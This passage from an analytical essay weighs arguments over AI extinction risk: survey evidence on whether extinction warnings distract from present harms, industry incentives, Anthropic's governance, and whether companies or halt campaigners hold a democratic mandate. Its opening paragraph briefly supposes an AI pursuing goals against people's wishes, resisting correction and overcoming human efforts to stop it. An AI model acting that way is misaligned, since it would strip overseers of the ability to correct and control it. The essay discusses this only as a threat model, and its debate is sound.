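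None of this shows that AI will cause extinction. METR's 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, and at that length the models fail half the time. To kill everyone, a system would also have to pursue some goal against people's wishes, resist correction and overcome human efforts to stop it. One of the two main arguments for expecting this is that capable agents will seek power whatever their goals are, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of that argument. A proof in complexity theory doesn't help settle that dispute. But critics can no longer dismiss the danger by saying that AI systems are weak, and a system that can do several days' programming should also make them more worried about jobs.

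### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a strong version of the distraction charge. It says that extinction warnings divert money and policy attention, and that the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test so far. It reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would not vary between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various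 harms, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Study 1: 3,000 people, US | Study 2: 3,000 people, US and UK | Study 3: 4,800 people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
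| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. A dash means the study didn't use that measure.

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, in the first study, about immediate harm too. Only the −0.42 in the second study fits the charge that warnings of extinction distract from present harm. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. People in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

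*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took this to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Survey participants who read five headlines can worry more about all the risks at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. A newer survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), measured how a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard changed his audience's views of existential risk, so it doesn't answer that question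 either.

The evidence about institutions is patchier, and some of it supports the critics. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning societal collapse. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating warnings of extinction. Two months later Britain held an international summit largely about catastrophic risk.

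But adding extinction to the list of AI risks doesn't remove the others. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute a new $1.1 million grant in August 2023, a few months after extinction warnings drew a surge of news coverage that spring. The press also still covers ordinary harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage emphasizes tangible effects, such as misuse and misinformation, more than academic research does.

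*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into steps. Critics would have to show that executives dominate policy debates, that extinction talk gave them that position, and that their presence draws attention from current harm. The paper grants that executives who lobby for self-regulation could well draw attention from current harm. But extinction talk may not have given them their influence, since the heads of very rich companies can usually get meetings anyway. Critics and safety advocates each think politicians listen to the other side. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a safety advocate's 2026 post, complains that policymakers "are still worried about the wrong risks".

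### Who gains from the warnings

Safety advocates reply that they can't have been advertising products that didn't exist yet. Yudkowsky founded his institute ten years before DeepMind and fifteen before OpenAI, and was soon warning about AI that nobody could control. Many safety advocates also campaign against the companies. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and more than 134,000 people have signed. Müller and Spielkamp say longtermists conveniently choose risks that don't threaten anyone's business model. That may be a fair criticism of a company's safety grants, but a ban would threaten the business model of every company racing to build superintelligence.

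Bender and Hanna tend to treat AGI companies and AI doomers as one group. Hanna told KQED that doomers aren't against building AI, and gave the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. She said he works at OpenAI, but he had quit in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

The charge is much stronger against the people who run the companies. In May 2023 Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), but both continued to build AI.

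Critics reply that the early warnings helped to create those companies. Torres said in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists "hyped-up AGI as this messianic thing", billionaires then bought into it, and now the same people are alarmed at how fast it is moving. AI Now says that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Altman's own account of what he owes Yudkowsky supports this, at least for OpenAI. It is a serious criticism of the doomers' judgement, since they helped to start the race they most feared. But the warning could still be true, and someone could accept this history, wish that Yudkowsky had kept quiet twenty years ago, and still want the companies stopped.

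## Does either side have a democratic mandate?

Nobody has voted on whether to build superintelligence or ban it. Torres calls the companies' race to build it a form of tyranny for this reason, while other critics say that safety advocates are also a small, unusual group trying to settle everyone's future. The charge is stronger against the companies, because they are already building the technology, while halt campaigners can only ask governments to stop them. But the campaigners' particular demands have less public support than their polls suggest.

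### The question the companies didn't ask

In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published on 4 September 2026, Torres argues that AGI companies lack the public's consent. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both praise democracy, but neither has asked the public whether it wants what they are building. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why those who were got to decide what happened to him. The election never took place, and OpenAI's board now includes Altman, a retired general and a former head of the Gates Foundation. Torres calls the promise a lie, but Altman described it as a plan, and dropping a plan doesn't show that he never meant to carry it out.

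The AI companies' chief executives also say that their product might kill everyone. Torres asks us to imagine a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing a new compound that could explode and kill everyone in North America. Torres thinks the authorities would rush to arrest its chief executive, and that a sane society would treat the AI companies the same way.

Some of the risk estimates behind this comparison are less firm than Torres suggests. Torres says Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that his technology kills everyone, but at an Axios event in September 2025 Amodei gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction. Altman's remark that AI will "most likely" lead to the end of the world dates from 2015, before OpenAI existed, and he followed it with a joke about the great companies people would build in the meantime. Musk's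 20 percent and Hassabis's "non-negligible" fit Torres's argument better. The comparison still holds, since no regulator would approve a fertiliser plant with even a 1 percent chance of wiping out a continent.

Torres also writes that the companies have "not once" asked for the public's views, which isn't quite true. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company collected people's opinions on what values a model should have and then trained a model on them. But both companies asked only how AI should behave, not whether to build more powerful versions of it. There is no reason to put that second question to a vote if superintelligence is inevitable, and James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University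 College Cork, writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology's "prophets" present it as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe.

### Permission, accountability and resemblance

"Mandate" can mean at least three things. One is authorisation, where someone with the right to decide has said yes. Another is accountability, where the people affected can demand reasons and can punish or remove whoever made the decision. The third is representativeness, where the people deciding resemble those affected, or at least share their values. A group can have one of these without another. A pollster's random sample, for example, is representative, but nobody has authorised it to decide anything.

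The companies can argue that they have authorisation by default. A firm in a free country doesn't need a referendum to sell a product, elected governments could have stopped the AI companies and haven't, and hundreds of millions of people choose to use chatbots. This is a good argument for chatbots but a poor one for superintelligence, because someone who signs up for ChatGPT accepts a risk for themselves, not for their neighbours. People need a licence to build a nuclear reactor, and by the chief executives' own estimates superintelligence is far more dangerous. A company could reply that it no longer believes those estimates, but it would then have to explain why it keeps repeating them.

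Accountability is weaker still. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and warned investors in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Those investors will have little say, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything, however many shares anyone else buys. If most of them can't agree how to cast it, it follows the public shareholders' votes. Their control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share, which lets the trustees elect a majority of the board. The trust has five seats, one of them empty, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman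 of the Federal Reserve.

The trust is meant to keep the company to its mission, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who shares many of the safety advocates' fears, doubts that it will do much for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry has to.

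Founder control is common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. Giving ordinary shareholders more votes wouldn't have made Anthropic democratic, because people buy those votes and most of the people at risk will never own a share. But unlike most founders of social networks, the people who control Anthropic think their product might kill everyone, and they have set up the company so that nobody outside it can vote them out.

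### An unrepresentative minority

The best-known version of the charge against safety advocates came from two researchers in their own field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

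Few people hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet the approach has shaped how existential risk is defined. Under Bostrom's original definition, extinction in a nuclear war next year and a billion years of peaceful and equal life without major technological progress would both count as existential catastrophes. Someone who values freedom or equality more than technology would rank those outcomes very differently.

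Cremer and Kemp called the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as people with decision-making power whom a random draw would be unlikely to pick. The field's researchers cluster in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, billionaires pay for much of their work, and governments listen to them. That worried Cremer and Kemp because some of the field's ideas would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Bostrom, for example, has discussed having everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones, so that the state could stop anyone about to use an invention that could destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to consider the field's recommendations, and ordinary people to approve them, before anyone acted on them.

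This criticism applies to the halt campaigners less than one might expect. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and say that serious disagreement begins with which futures are worth protecting. So someone who wants a halt because AI might kill their children isn't imposing a techno-utopian philosophy on anyone, though someone who wants it so that posthumans can later settle the galaxy may be.

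Cremer and Kemp also complained that the field hardly ever proposed stopping a dangerous technology. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord called AI the largest existential risk of the coming century but recommended research into safe AGI rather than a moratorium. They replied that countries can agree to leave a technology alone, citing a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon. The halt campaigners have since taken up the option that Cremer and Kemp accused the field of neglecting.

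### Who pays, and who turns up

The funding is better evidence for the charge of elitism. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) says that the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin gave $650 million in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. She argues that such gifts buy intellectual credibility and influence with governments, and that societies should keep private money out of politics, journalism and education.

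The same rule would count heavily against the companies. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million to promote AI and says it has raised $140 million. Money helps both sides get heard, and the people whom neither side pays have the most trouble getting heard.

Some safety advocates admit that their community has cut itself off from outsiders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey from about 2024 that asked 17 prominent experts what mistakes their community was making. Their main complaints were that it was too theoretical and "too insular". Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders can't easily trust people's stated motives when those motives keep leading to the same results as deliberate power-seeking. Daniel Filan of METR compared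 the situation to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

The makeup of the AI safety field makes the problem worse. A 2025 poll by Seismic found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety. When campaigners marched on Anthropic's office in San Francisco in March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men and nearly all white.

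They disagree about whether to do anything about it. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a mass movement would take up every popular complaint about AI and drop the concern about extinction. He thinks it could also damage the field's main assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks this is a way of avoiding politics. He says Congress will pass something about AI sooner or later, and whoever has organised by then will shape it. Leicht may be right about tactics, but a group that wants to make rules for everyone and sees public involvement as a danger to those rules is behaving as Cremer and Kemp said it would.

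### The critics aren't elected either

Torres also wants AGI development stopped. The September essay says that a sane society would shut the companies down immediately and put their chief executives on trial, and it urges readers to boycott AI, join protests and call their representatives. Most halt campaigners ask for less. Torres and these campaigners disagree about motives and about what should happen after a halt. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres argues that even a superintelligence "aligned" with the TESCREAL worldview would probably end our species, so a campaigner who wants a pause until the technology is controllable is only postponing the danger. That gives Torres a good reason to argue over when a ban should end, but not to oppose one now.

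Nobody elected Gebru, Torres, Bender or Hanna, and no voter can remove them. They have no more authorisation than Yudkowsky does. Their claim to be representative is also uncertain. They draw attention to people whom the industry tends to ignore, such as badly paid data workers, but these people haven't chosen them as spokespeople. When Torres writes "we don't want that future", Torres is guessing what several billion people want.

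The critics' lack of a mandate doesn't discredit them, because people need a mandate to decide for others, not to make an argument, write a book or lobby a senator. For the same reason, the critics can fairly use the lack of a mandate against the companies, which are trying to build AGI without waiting for anyone's approval, but not against the halt campaigners, who are making demands just as the critics are.

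### Letting governments decide

The halt campaigners' main reply is that they want legislatures and treaties to make the decision, rather than making it themselves. ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, sends politicians unsolicited emails offering to brief them. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reported in February that the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 had backed its campaign on superintelligence and extinction. Policy experts had warned him that politicians would refuse to discuss either subject.

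The 112 parliamentarians are a minority of Parliament, since the House of Commons alone has 650 members, and some of them sit in the unelected House of Lords. They also endorsed a campaign for binding regulation, which is a weaker step than voting for a worldwide ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol on 29 April 2026 and called for progress towards a treaty to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported. Vermont's voters can remove Sanders if they dislike this, but they have no such power over Amodei.

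The campaigners also argue that building superintelligence and pausing aren't equivalent, because building it exposes everyone to a possibly irreversible risk they haven't accepted. A pause leaves people roughly where they are, and a later government can end it.

A pause on advanced AI would not be fully reversible. If the technology would speed up the search for a cancer treatment, some people will die during the pause who would otherwise have lived, and no later government can undo that. Drug regulators routinely make this trade when they withhold new drugs from patients who want them until the maker has shown the drugs are safe. Most people accept this because the rule protects them too and elected politicians can change it. The comparison supports the campaigners if their halt includes a test that developers could pass and puts someone accountable in charge of it. It gives much less support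 to Torres's permanent ban.

A worldwide halt would also bind people who never had a vote on it. China's government, for example, could sign a treaty without its citizens' consent. Enforcement is harder to reconcile with consent. Crary quotes Yudkowsky's proposal, published in *Time* in 2023, that governments should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky meant this to apply even to countries outside the agreement, whose people would not have consented even through their governments.

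Cremer and Kemp give another reason for caution. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to greatly expand official secrecy and to let a single person order a nuclear attack. Governments that had to find every large cluster of AI chips might also give their security agencies a lot of power. None of this shows that a halt would be wrong, especially if the alternative is extinction. But the campaigners need to say who would inspect the data centres and who would oversee the inspectors.

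### What the public has agreed to

Polls show that many Americans dislike AI. In a 2026 Pew survey that Torres cites, half of US adults said its growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Glassdoor found that 43 percent of US employees viewed AI positively, down from 81 percent in 2019. NBC News found that voters had a lower net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Torres infers that the public would probably end the whole enterprise if it could vote on it. None of these surveys asked about ending it, and many people dislike things they don't want to ban.

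Polls that ask about a ban have often come from its supporters. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI at all, or at least not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. In Britain, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 60 percent supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

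Those are large majorities, and the companies have no comparable evidence of public support for the race. But the American figure combines two groups with different aims. People who answered "until it is safe" are close to Yudkowsky's position, and those who answered "never" are close to Stop AI's and Torres's, so neither camp can claim the full 64 percent as its mandate. We also don't know how many would have agreed if the question had mentioned slower medical research or an attack on a country that refused to comply. OpenAI reported that teams it funded found that public opinion on AI often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, which is another reason not to treat one poll as a lasting mandate.

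The public may also want a halt for different reasons than the campaigners do. In the Seismic poll, extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. A law protecting jobs might satisfy someone who wants to stop AI because it threatens their job, but it would do nothing to prevent extinction.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban that would stay in place until there is scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in." This answers Torres's complaint more directly than anything the companies have offered, but it is one-sided because it requires public support to end the ban and not to start it. The statement has many signatories, but they chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

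Elections are a better source of authority, but they bundle many issues together. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found that groups supporting AI safety did well, the industry's groups did badly, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It also found that AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

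The new Congress will have the authority to regulate the companies, and voters can remove its members if they regulate badly. A treaty would need more than a worried public, because someone has to decide which systems it covers, who inspects them, what happens to countries that refuse and when the treaty ends. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve the text, and a campaign about jobs, electricity bills and chatbots gives them little idea of what it should contain.
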